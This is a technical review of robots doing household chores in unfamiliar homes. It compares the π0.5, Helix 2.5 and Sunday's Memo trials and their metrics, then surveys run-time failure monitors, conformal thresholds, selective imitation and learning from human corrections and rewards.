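Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* points out that in an ordinary living room, people leave objects in unpredictable places, furniture leaves only narrow paths, and towels and pillows change shape when the robot moves them. A household robot also has to put its body in the right place, unlike an arm fixed to a table, which only has to deal with what is within its reach. To make a bed, for example, the robot may have to go around to the far side, and if it stands too far away, it can't reach the duvet however accurately it moves its arms.

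Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) says cloth is difficult because a garment hides parts of itself and rarely lies the same way twice. A recording of one crumpled shirt therefore never exactly matches the next shirt. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* calls explicit models of a towel's shape brittle and unreliable, and the company's policy instead maps images directly to movements. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) ranks folding a single towel among the trickiest tasks robots have attempted.

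Lighting also varies between homes, and it affected how often Cowling's robot arm started moving. Chores take many steps, so a small failure rate per step adds up. The robot must also know where things belong. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), a summary of the company's home tests, gives the example of clothes, which ideally go in a hamper or closet, not on the bed. General knowledge is enough to decide that, but not to decide which of two shelves a particular owner prefers.

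### π0.5 in three homes

Physical Intelligence recorded about 400 hours of chores in about 100 homes, using wheeled robots with two arms. These recordings supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. *π0.5*, the full paper on the policy by Black, Brown and colleagues, describes the rest as recordings from other robots, labelled subtasks, and images and text from the web.

To handle long chores, π0.5 works in two stages. Given an instruction $\ell$ such as "clean the bedroom" and an observation $o_t$, it first produces a subtask in words, $\hat\ell$, such as "pick up the pillow". It then produces a one-second chunk of 50 actions for that subtask:

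$$\pi(a_{t:t+H},\,\hat\ell \mid o_t,\ell) = \pi(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell\mid o_t,\ell).$$

The action stage receives the subtask but not the original instruction, so a wrong subtask leads to wrong movements even if the robot carries them out well.

The company tested the policy in three real kitchens and three real bedrooms. The rooms and the objects were new, but the training data included all the chores. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and laundry in a basket. Many trials lasted two to five minutes. The company's own robot operators ran ten trials of each task in each home and scored them by points. For the dishes, the robot earned one point for each of four dishes it picked up and another for each one it put in the sink. A robot that picked up all four but dropped two on the floor would score 75% without finishing the chore.

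Black and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded consistently in each home, but they measured average progress rather than success rate. They also excluded some trials that ended early because of robot faults, time limits or other causes. For example, if a robot finishes eight of ten trials, fails one and has one cancelled, its success rate is 80% if the cancelled trial counts as a failure and 89% if it is excluded.

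For more controlled comparisons, the company built mock kitchens and bedrooms, where progress was similar to that in the real homes. A separate test in unseen kitchens measured whether the robot could move the one object named in the instruction. It had five to choose from, and the right one stood farther away than the others, so a robot that ignored the instruction would pick it at most about 20% of the time. Physical Intelligence gives these success rates for different mixtures of training data:

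| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory recordings from various robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without recordings of stationary arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The new objects included a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles. They only had to go into a drawer, while the familiar objects had to go into a drawer in some trials and a sink in others, so the new objects were not necessarily easier than the familiar ones. Web data made a large difference only with the new kinds of object, probably because it helped the policy recognise them.

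Black and colleagues also varied the number of homes and other places in the wheeled robots' recordings from 3 to 104. Each version of the policy trained on the same number of distinct samples, so any difference came from the variety of places. Average progress on four chores in the mock rooms generally rose with the number of places. With 104 places, the policy did about as well as a control policy that also trained on data from the test rooms, so unfamiliar surroundings were probably no longer the main cause of its remaining failures. Policies trained only on the wheeled robots' recordings did much worse, even when those recordings came from the test rooms.

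Some of the failures involved the home itself, such as unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were hard for the robot to open. In others, the robot's arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, or the policy opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. Repeatedly opening the drawer is a mistake in choosing subtasks, but on average π0.5 did better in the mock rooms when it chose its own subtasks than when a human expert chose them. Black and colleagues leave to future work more complex instructions, owners' preferences, and the memory a robot would need to recall where things are stored.

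### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

Figure, which makes humanoid robots, rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for its test. The company's chief executive announced the test on 17 September (Adcock, 2026). The earlier Helix 02 policy had learned from data recorded where the robot would work. Helix 2.5 instead trained first on Index, a large collection of human behaviour recordings, and then on separate data for each of three chores.

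The tests were "zero-shot" in that the homes and objects were new to the robot, though the chores were not, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report from Tencent's technology news service. Figure had collected the chore data in other places. Before the trials, an AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in that data. Similar items may still appear in Index, although none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of it.

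Each chore had 140 trials. The counts come from 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article by the technology publication GeekPark.

| Chore | What the robot had to achieve | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows in place, duvet the right way round, smooth and pulled up far enough | 94 | 67% |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 87 | 62% |
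| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 | 40% |
| All three | | 237 of 420 | 56% |

Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as failed if it ran over time or a person had to step in for safety. One fixed version of the policy did each chore in every home. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) describes the evaluation as blind, but Figure ran it and chose the homes and chores itself.

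The success rate for toys is low partly because the robot has to collect 14 of them. If failures are independent, a 40% chance of collecting all 14 means a success rate of about 94% per toy. The same calculation gives 89% for each of the four towels.

The company also published about four hours of video. In one scene described in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law*, the robot missed its last object, changed its angle and tried again. A person handed it a basket in that scene. In another scene, the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels. 极客公园 remarks that the rented homes looked much like well-lit show homes. The trials are therefore weaker evidence of how the robot would perform in dark or very untidy rooms.

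The uncertainty of the 56% depends on how much trials in the same home resemble each other. With $n$ trials in total, $m$ in each home, a success rate $p$ and a correlation $\rho$ between trials in one home, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]}.$$

If all 420 trials are independent, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. With 14 trials per home and a correlation of 0.1 between trials in the same home, it is about 7 points, the same as for 183 independent trials. That correlation would mean the true success rate varies between homes with a standard deviation of about 16 points, which is plausible because the 2024 scaling study found a similar spread between places. Neither margin accounts for differences between Bay Area rentals and other homes.

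### The effect of pretraining on human behaviour

Figure tested a second policy with the same architecture and chore data but without pretraining on Index. It succeeded in 9% of trials, 47 percentage points below the first policy. Both policies started from the same arrangements of objects, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The second policy started from random weights, with no pretraining. The comparison therefore shows that pretraining on human behaviour is much better than none, but not that it is better than starting from a vision-language model, which is the usual method and the one Helix 02 used.

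Figure also trained four models, doubling the amount of Index data each time. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next action. From the three models trained on less data, the company could predict the fourth model's error to within 0.54% of the whole range. Figure calls this a scaling law for transfer from humans to humanoids. However, the law describes prediction error, which was a poor guide to success when Cowling tested policies trained on the same recordings as one another.

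Sunday found a closer link when it varied the pretraining data. As the amount or quality of the data increased, validation loss fell and the success rate rose almost in a straight line. But each line is based on only a few amounts of data, and none can continue beyond 100% success. Figure's curve alone doesn't show how much more data Helix would need to reach 90%.

### The dispute over generalisation

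Two competitors quickly criticised the Helix results, 极客公园 reports. Tony Zhao, Sunday's chief executive, pointed to the 183 failures and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. A home may contain fragile objects, children and pets, so an owner needs to know how often the robot fails before leaving it unsupervised. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots at another company, argued that generalisation means a system works in a new place every time, and that a 44% failure rate proves imitation learning cannot generalise.

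Ensslen's definition combines how often a policy fails with how much more often it fails in a new place, but a test can measure these separately. A policy that fails 44% of the time in every kitchen, including the one where it trained, is unreliable, but it does no worse in a new kitchen. Figure's comparison with Helix 02 suggests that the new homes did not cause all of Helix 2.5's failures. A Helix 02 policy trained for the same chores on data from its own test site had a similar success rate, although it used twice as much chore data as Helix 2.5. The two policies also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show exactly how many failures the new homes caused.

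A better test runs the same policy in familiar and unfamiliar settings. Sunday tested its folding policy, ACT-2, this way in July 2026. The company pretrained five versions on different amounts of human recordings, gave each the same further training on its own robots, and measured each success rate over 50 evaluations.

| Share of pretraining data used | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
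| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without pretraining, the policy worked well where the company had trained it but rarely worked elsewhere. Pretraining on even a small part of the human data removed most of that difference. This is evidence that imitation can generalise, at least for folding clothes. Fifty successes in fifty evaluations are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%, so the last row does not show that the gap is exactly zero.

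The quality of the recordings also mattered. The model's success rate was 92.3% when it was trained on half of the data chosen for quality, and 64.1% with a random half. Sunday also trained four copies of the model, each on a single demonstration of a different folding technique. Each copy could then use its new technique on a garment that was not in its demonstration.

### Sunday's folding tests

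People wore sensor gloves to record the demonstrations used to train ACT-2. Sunday has sent these gloves to more than 2,000 paid contributors in about 500 homes, according to humanoid.guide. The robot, Memo, moves on wheels.

In Sunday's main July test, Memo folded and stacked 778 garments in 785 attempts, a success rate of 99.1%, in homes not in its training data. The garments included shirts, trousers, leggings and shorts in many sizes. Sunday excluded socks, underwear, bras and accessories because people usually pair, sort or hang them. The robot received no extra training for any home or garment.

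An attempt counted as a success if Memo folded the garment and added it to the stack without help. One annotator graded each attempt from a recording and a second reviewed the grade, using rules Sunday had set beforehand. The neatness of the fold affected a separate score out of five stars. A shirt with edges more than two inches out of line lost one star but still counted as a success. The average score was 4.72, and 73.8% of the completed folds had no listed flaw.

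Seven failures in 785 attempts give a 95% interval for the failure rate of about 0.4% to 1.8%, if the attempts are independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because garments folded in the same room share its bed, lighting and camera views. Success was 98.0% on dark sheets and 99.2% on light ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Memo took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, including its own retries.

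### The Memo beta

In autumn 2026, Sunday placed Memo robots with households from the waiting list for its test programme. A year earlier, the company had planned to select 50 households (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) gives the first results, which cover 20 homes. Over several weeks, the robots carried out 121 folding missions and handled 1,860 garments. Sunday did not retrain the policy for any of the homes, and it reports no hardware failures.

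Nobody controlled Memo remotely for 99.8% of the task time. This figure does not measure how many missions or garments the robot completed correctly. If Memo spent ten minutes failing to fold a blouse and nobody took over, those ten minutes would raise the figure.

By a rough calculation, the share of missions completed without remote control could be anywhere from zero to about 98%. An average mission had about 15 garments and would take about 36 minutes at the speed measured in July, so all 121 missions would take about 72 hours. Remote control for 0.2% of that time is about nine minutes. Sunday says that interventions lasted less than three minutes on average, so there were probably at least three. Three interventions in different missions would leave about 98% of missions without remote control. But the nine minutes could also have been spread over every mission, at about four seconds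 each.

The July success rate doesn't provide the missing information. If it also held in the beta, the robot would have failed on about 17 of the 1,860 garments, and about 13% of missions would have included at least one failure, assuming failures were independent. Those failures would affect the 99.8% only if an operator took control. The number of missions finished without help in each home would be much more informative.

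Unlike a company-run trial in a rented house, the beta tested Memo in households' own homes, with their own laundry, and the households gave feedback on what it could do. But they had volunteered to try an early product, so they may be more tolerant of mistakes than other customers, or more willing to prepare a room for the robot.

### Paid cleaning services

Some customers already pay for cleaning by humanoid robots. The San Francisco company Gatsby launched a service on 14 May 2026 at $150 per apartment, according to *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026). Its platform can use different robots, and the company does not manufacture its own. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a San Francisco company's cleaning service as a bet that humanoids can cope with the clutter that earlier automation could not handle.

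The price is evidence of demand rather than reliability, because a customer may be satisfied even if a remote operator or a visiting employee did the hardest parts of the cleaning. Comparing such a service with the home trials would require knowing how many cleans the robots finished and how much human work each clean took.

### Comparing the trials

The main results use different units:

| Trial | What the company measured | What lowered the result |
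|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Steps completed in a chore | A missed step |
| Helix 2.5 | Whole chores completed | One unfinished item, a safety intervention or running out of time |
| ACT-2 folding test | Single garments folded and stacked | A garment not folded and stacked without help |
| Memo beta | Task time without remote control | Time under remote control |

If failures are independent, a robot that folds each garment correctly 99.1% of the time would fold four in a row correctly 96% of the time. Helix 2.5 folded all four of its towels 62% of the time. But the 34-point difference doesn't measure how much better one policy is than the other. Figure's robot folded towels within a time limit, while Sunday's folded clothes using a policy that the company had refined mainly for that chore. Helix 2.5 also used the same pretrained model for bed-making and tidying, although each chore had its own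 policy.

The small number of homes also makes the averages imprecise. If progress varied between homes by 16 points, as in the Helix example, an average over three homes would have a margin of error of about 18 points, even with unlimited trials in each home. The π0.5 trial is good evidence that a policy can work in new homes, but a poor basis for estimating average performance across all homes.

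Each company also chose the chores and scored its own robot. When outside evaluators tested π0.5 in RoboColosseum, it rarely completed tasks it had not been specifically trained on. On a separate set of tasks with the same type of arm, it usually succeeded after further training on demonstrations from the test site. But in Physical Intelligence's mock rooms, data from the test site made little difference once the policy had trained in 104 places. This is probably because π0.5 had already learned the chores in the mock rooms, whereas in RoboColosseum both the tasks and the places were new.

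## Detecting unfamiliar situations while the robot works

Helix 2.5 failed in 183 of its 420 trials in unfamiliar homes. Failures like these would do less harm if the robot stopped or called a person in time. A run-time monitor is a program that computes a score from the robot's observations and actions during a rollout and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score may measure how unfamiliar the observation is, how uncertain the policy is, or how likely the robot is to fail.

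### Unfamiliar, uncertain or about to fail

These conditions often coincide, but each can occur without the others.

An observation is unfamiliar if it differs from everything in the training data. If the owner spreads a bright new tablecloth under the mug, the camera images are unfamiliar, but a robust policy may still put the mug away.

A policy is uncertain if the actions it might choose for one observation differ widely. Suppose a familiar towel lies in its usual place, and demonstrators gripped it at different points along its edge. Actions sampled from the policy will also be spread along the edge, even though every grip works.

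A failure is impending if the robot will not complete the task unless something changes. This can happen even in a familiar situation. For example, a policy may consistently aim a centimetre too high on a familiar mug in a familiar kitchen, so that the gripper slips off. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) trained five copies of a policy and used disagreement between them as a warning. Disagreement separated unsafe moments from safe ones hardly better than guessing (0.525, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action.

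### Distance from the training data

A simple novelty monitor uses the policy's own vision network to turn the observation into a list of numbers $z$, and compares $z$ with the values from earlier successful runs. With $\mu$ as their mean and $\Sigma$ as their covariance, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the earlier runs hardly varied. The lookup-table policy's alarm works on a similar principle.

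Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation, tested such monitors on two simulated arms that close the lids of a box. With boxes scaled beyond the training range, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three distance monitors raised an alarm in every run, including the successful ones, so they detected the unfamiliar boxes but did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

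### Disagreement between successive action chunks

Agia's monitor, STAC, checks whether the policy's consecutive predictions agree. Suppose the policy predicts 16 actions, carries out eight, and then predicts 16 more. The last eight actions of the first prediction and the first eight of the second cover the same moments. If the scene develops as it did in training, these overlapping actions should agree.

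Comparing one old chunk with one new chunk would cause false alarms, because a policy that can pass a sugar bowl on either side may sample "left" and then "right". STAC therefore samples many chunks each time, 256 in some tasks, and measures the statistical distance $D$ between the old and new distributions. The score after $j$ comparisons is the running total

$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} D(\text{old}_i,\ \text{new}_i).$$

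STAC caught 99% of failures in the box task but only 12% in another simulated task, where the robots had to cover an object with a cloth. The policy usually failed the cloth task by letting go too early, in a smooth and consistent movement.

A running total also grows with the length of the run, and failed runs tend to last longer because they continue until the time limit. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, concluded that cumulative scores detect failures mainly by how long the run lasts. When they applied STAC to recent steps only, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) was 71% on a block-pushing task. Agia had reported more than 90% for the cumulative version on that task, but the two tests also used different thresholds.

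*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines distance from familiar data with consistency between action chunks. It uses actions that the VLA has already generated, so it doesn't need to draw many extra samples.

### Lack of progress

To detect failures in which the robot still moves smoothly, Agia gave a general vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model wrote questions about the robot's movements, answered them, and classified the run as "ok" or "failure". When it was given a single image instead of the video, it classified nearly every successful run of the box task as a failure.

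The best model depended on the task. GPT-4o raised no false alarm in 91% of successful runs in one set of box tests but in only 5% in the cloth task, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which is fast enough for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to hit something. Agia's system, Sentinel, therefore runs STAC alongside the video model and raises an alarm if either detects a failure.

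### Requiring two signals at once

FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only if the observation is unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain. It measures both over a short window of recent steps.

To detect unfamiliar observations, FIPER feeds the same $z$ to two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on successful runs. The two networks' outputs usually differ more on unfamiliar observations.

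For uncertainty, it samples many action chunks, divides the space of gripper positions into cells, and computes the entropy at each step of the chunk:

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in cell $c$. If half the samples go left of the sugar bowl and half go right, each half within one cell, the entropy is only 1 bit, however far apart the paths are. If the samples spread evenly over 64 cells, it is 6 bits. Entropy is thus low for a clear choice between two good paths, whereas variance would be high.

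Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real-robot tasks: folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. The chair runs came from Agia's experiments. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 67% for its novelty score alone and 74% for entropy alone. These figures are probably somewhat high, because Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type based on performance on the same five tasks. They did the same for the rival methods.

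| Monitor and test | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of alarm in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, closing a box | 99% | 6% | 14.7 s of 24 s, with changed boxes |
| Sentinel, closing a box | 100% | 13% | 14.3 s of 24 s, with changed boxes |
| Sentinel, covering an object | 88% | 11% | 8.7 s of 13 s, with changed positions |
| STAC, pushing a real chair | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
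| Sentinel, pushing a real chair | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |
| FIPER, average of five tasks | 92% | 35% | 30% of the maximum run length |

The chair results for STAC and Sentinel come from only ten failed and ten successful runs. The detection times are measured from the start of the run, not from the robot's mistake, so they do not show how much time a person would have to prevent damage.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

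Developers rarely have a representative collection of failures, so they often set the threshold from successes alone. Conformal prediction does this without assuming any particular distribution of scores:

1. Run the policy under normal conditions until it has succeeded $n$ times, and record the highest score in each successful run.
2. Sort these $n$ scores from lowest to highest.
3. To limit false alarms to a share $\alpha$ of successful runs, use the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold.

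With 50 successful runs and $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the 49th score, the second-highest. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top two places, so the probability of a false alarm at any point in the run is 2/51, or 3.9%. The probability applies to the whole run because step 1 uses each run's highest score.

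Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 successful runs. Agia had ten successful runs for the real chair, so even a threshold set at the highest of their scores only guarantees a rate of at most 1/11, or about 9%.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of successful runs that a developer might have collected.

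When conditions change, the new run is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If evening light raises all the scores, many successful evening runs may cross a threshold set from daylight runs. Switching from a person to the policy can have the same effect. When Agia set the threshold from the original demonstrations, false alarms rose significantly because the policy's own rollouts differ from the demonstrations. Römer and colleagues tried a conformal threshold with limits between 1% and 10%, but 16% of successful runs raised an alarm, probably because most of their test runs used changed objects or positions. FIPER's 92% detection rate came from a more sensitive threshold that has no conformal guarantee.

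New tasks are another such change for VLAs. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its threshold on successful runs of three simulated tasks and tests it on seven others, where the conformal guarantee does not apply. *SAFECAST* (2026) uses deliberately altered scenes in training and calibration to make detection more robust. Identifying the type of failure seems to transfer poorly to new tasks. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a monitor for a real robot identified the correct type about 55% of the time on familiar tasks but only 13% to 22% of the time on new ones, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

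### How many alarms are false

A low false-alarm rate does not mean that most alarms are correct. Suppose that 5% of runs fail, and that a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, it catches 45 of the 50 failures and raises 47.5 false alarms on average in the 950 successes. The share of alarms that are false is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 51\%.$$

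The same monitor gives very different results with better and worse policies:

| Runs that fail | Failures caught per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44%, as for Helix 2.5 | 396 | 28 | 7% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
| 1%, close to ACT-2's rate per garment | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |

A monitor has to improve along with the policy, because a larger share of its alarms are false when the policy fails less often. At FIPER's average detection and false-alarm rates, 88% of alarms would be false if 5% of runs failed. False alarms also add up over a long job. If each garment independently had a 5% chance of triggering one, 54% of 15-garment laundry missions would include at least one.

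### Selective imitation

A monitor is usually added to a finished policy. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, instead made stopping part of the learning problem, which they call selective imitation. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, receives ordinary demonstrations from the training environment and recordings of the same expert in the new environment. The new recordings show the situations but not the expert's actions. For a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, the algorithm works as follows:

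1. Find the candidate policies that match every demonstrated action, and choose one to control the robot.
2. Use the new recordings to select a small group of the others as validators. The selection aims to ensure that, wherever any matching candidate would depart from the chosen policy, some validator has already done so or does so at that step.
3. Run the chosen policy, and stop before acting as soon as any validator would choose a different action.

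For example, demonstrations on a dry counter fit both "push the mug at normal speed" and "push more slowly if the counter shines". The two rules give different speeds on the visibly wet counters in the new recordings. If one rule controls the robot and the other is a validator, the robot stops when it meets such a counter. The expert's policy is assumed to be among the candidates, so any action they all agree on must be the expert's.

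The guarantee limits two quantities. One is how often the robot stops in the training environment. The other is how much more cost it incurs than the expert before stopping in the new environment, as a share of the largest possible total cost. With $n$ recordings of each kind and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, both are at most

$$6\sqrt{\frac{6k\ln|\Pi|}{n}}, \qquad k = \lceil \log_2(5/\delta)\rceil,$$

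with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $n \ge 6k\ln|\Pi|$. The length of the task does not appear. But for a million candidates and 95% confidence, bringing the limit down to 10% takes about two million recordings of each kind. The formula explains why the method can work but is no guide to how much data a household robot would need.

In simulation, 30 demonstrations were enough for useful results. Goel and colleagues tested approximate versions of the algorithm on five control tasks, with an expert taking over after each stop. When they made a pendulum 40% heavier, these handovers closed 99.8% of the performance gap between the policy and the expert, and the algorithm stopped 2.4% of familiar runs. For a two-legged walker with its motor torque cut to 40%, they closed 51% of the gap. In four of the five tasks, simpler rules based on disagreement within a group of policies did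 about as well.

The validators must be able to disagree. For the walker, validators that were near-copies of the policy closed only 16% of the gap. Ahmed and Begum's five copies, which agreed with each other, had a similar weakness.

### Steering back instead of stopping

TAIL-Safe tries to correct the action. It scores whether the target object is in view, whether the image resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network weights these scores by the stage of the task, since the gripper inevitably hides the object during a grasp. The combined score $h$ is positive when the situation looks safe. A second network estimates the lowest score still to come:

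$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \min\big(h(s_t,a_t),\ \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the proposed action, and $\gamma$ a factor that discounts later steps. If $Q$ is negative, the program changes the action in small steps in the direction that raises $Q$ fastest, until $Q$ is no longer negative or ten steps have passed.

Learning $Q$ requires failures, which Ahmed and Begum collected from about 500 rollouts per task in a simulated copy of the workspace. On a real arm with displaced objects, the success rate then rose from 25% to 100% for picking up a sweet and from 20% to 100% for moving an object to a bowl. They report 50 runs per condition, but 25% of 50 is not a whole number, so the exact counts are unclear.

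The correction works only near the training conditions. The estimates of $Q$ became unreliable when objects moved more than 5 cm or turned more than 30 degrees. In the conference abstract, Ahmed and Begum describe states from which the policy is "guaranteed to succeed", but in the full paper they say this assurance is empirical, not formal.

### When stopping is unsafe or useless

Stopping is safe only if the robot can hold its position without causing harm. An arm above an empty table usually can. A robot that freezes while holding a pan over a lit stove or standing in a doorway creates a new danger, and a humanoid has to keep balancing even when it stands still. These robots need a safe way to end the task, such as putting the pan down, but they may have to do this in the same situation that the policy cannot handle.

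An alarm can also come too late. In one version of a video game that Goel and colleagues tested, handing control to the expert late led to worse results than never handing it over. TAIL-Safe gave an average of 0.41 seconds' warning, which is enough for an automatic correction but not for a remote operator who first has to understand the scene.

Some failures happen in situations that look familiar, so a monitor can't detect them. When Goel and colleagues shoved the simulated walker once at the start, stopping did not help, because the later states looked familiar again. A monitor would also find nothing unfamiliar in the case of the owner who keeps mugs on an open shelf.

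Stopping achieves little if nobody can take over. SeqRejectron limits how often the robot stops in the training environment but not in a new one. Goel and colleagues warn that if the new environment is very different, the robot could stop in nearly every run. They also assume that an expert can take over at any time without penalty. In a home without an operator on call, a robot that stops may avoid breaking the mug but will not move it off the counter.

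## Correcting a policy after imitation: human interventions and rewards

When a robot stops and an operator takes over, the operator can finish the task and also provide data for correcting the policy. A recording of the intervention starts in a situation that the policy's own errors produced and shows how to recover from it.

Expert demonstrations rarely show the policy's mistakes or how to recover from them, because a skilled operator seldom makes those mistakes. The policy's rollouts also show which mistakes are common enough to deserve more data. But a failed rollout doesn't show which action would have worked. A person can supply that action, or training can use a score that is higher for better attempts.

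### Human-gated correction

In human-gated correction, a person watches the robot, takes full control when they think it necessary, and returns control once the situation is safe. The corrections are added to the training data. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) proposed this variant of DAgger to improve safety and obtain better labels. It outperformed both DAgger and behaviour cloning on a simulated and a real driving task.

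A rollout with a takeover contains the policy's ordinary actions, the mistake that alarmed the person, and the correction. *HG-DAgger* trains only on the correction. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) describes three later methods that treat the rest differently:

| Method | How it uses the rollout |
|---|---|
| IWR | Imitates the correction, and also the robot's earlier actions with a lower weight |
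| Sirius | Does the same, but discards a short stretch just before the takeover |
| EIL | Learns from the takeovers which situations and actions are good, instead of imitating the corrections directly |

Sirius discards the actions just before each human correction because people need time to react. At 50 steps per second, a half-second delay leaves 25 bad actions before each correction, and a policy trained on them would learn the mistake as well as the correction.

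### When people intervene

People don't correct a random sample of the policy's mistakes. *MILE* (2025) models the decision to take over as a comparison between the person's own action $a_h$ and the action $\hat a$ that they expect from the robot. In simplified notation,

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,\hat a)] - c\big),$$

where $Q$ is the value of an action in state $s$, $c$ is the effort of intervening, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $c$ is 1, a mistake that costs 1.5 units leads to a takeover 69% of the time, and one that costs 0.2 units only 21% of the time. Small inefficiencies therefore rarely get corrected. A person who overestimates the robot also intervenes too late, because the decision depends on what they expect it to do.

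Experiments have found patterns in when people correct robots and how often their corrections help. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled. A reference estimate of each action's value rated the person's action above the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Participants in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) often waited until the end of the task to correct the robot, and their decisions about when to do so depended on its earlier motion as well as its current state. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices intervened significantly earlier than more experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself.

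If an operator always waits until a gripper has drifted 4 cm from a mug before taking over, the corrections show how to return from 4 cm but not from 1 cm, where a small adjustment would have been enough. An operator who always took over at 1 cm would provide no examples of recovering from larger errors. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) accounts for the delay in training by assuming that a person intervenes once the accumulated error passes a threshold, and it infers from the takeovers which behaviour the person prefers.

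The robot can also decide when to call for help. ThriftyDAgger, described in Gao and colleagues' *Physical AI* survey, hands control to a person when several copies of the policy disagree or when the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a general-purpose model that scores progress. These methods don't need a person to watch constantly, but they have the weaknesses of any run-time monitor.

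### How π*0.6 learns from practice

Physical Intelligence combined corrections with rewards in π*0.6, a VLA from November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, argue that corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything. A takeover disrupts the task, even experts correct inconsistently, and a person can't easily improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. Their training method, RECAP, also uses the episodes in which nobody intervened:

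1. The developers pretrain a value function and the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. The value function estimates how far the robot is from finishing.
2. They fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the target task.
3. The robot practises the task. People label each episode as a success or failure, and in some episodes an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
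4. The value function trains on all the data for the task and then rates the recorded actions as better or worse than a threshold. Corrections always count as better.
5. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the rating as an extra input. When it runs on the robot, this input is always set to "better". Steps 3 to 5 can then repeat.

The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful episode, and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. Apart from rescaling, the value $V(o_t)$ in an episode that will succeed is therefore minus the number of steps left. The rating comes from the advantage, which measures whether the robot got closer to finishing than the value function predicted:

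$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

During practice, $N$ is 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and has an estimated 500 steps left. If the estimate is 430 one second later, the advantage is $-50 - 430 + 500 = 20$, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the original estimate. If it instead drops a sleeve and the estimate rises to 600, the advantage is −150. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counted as better.

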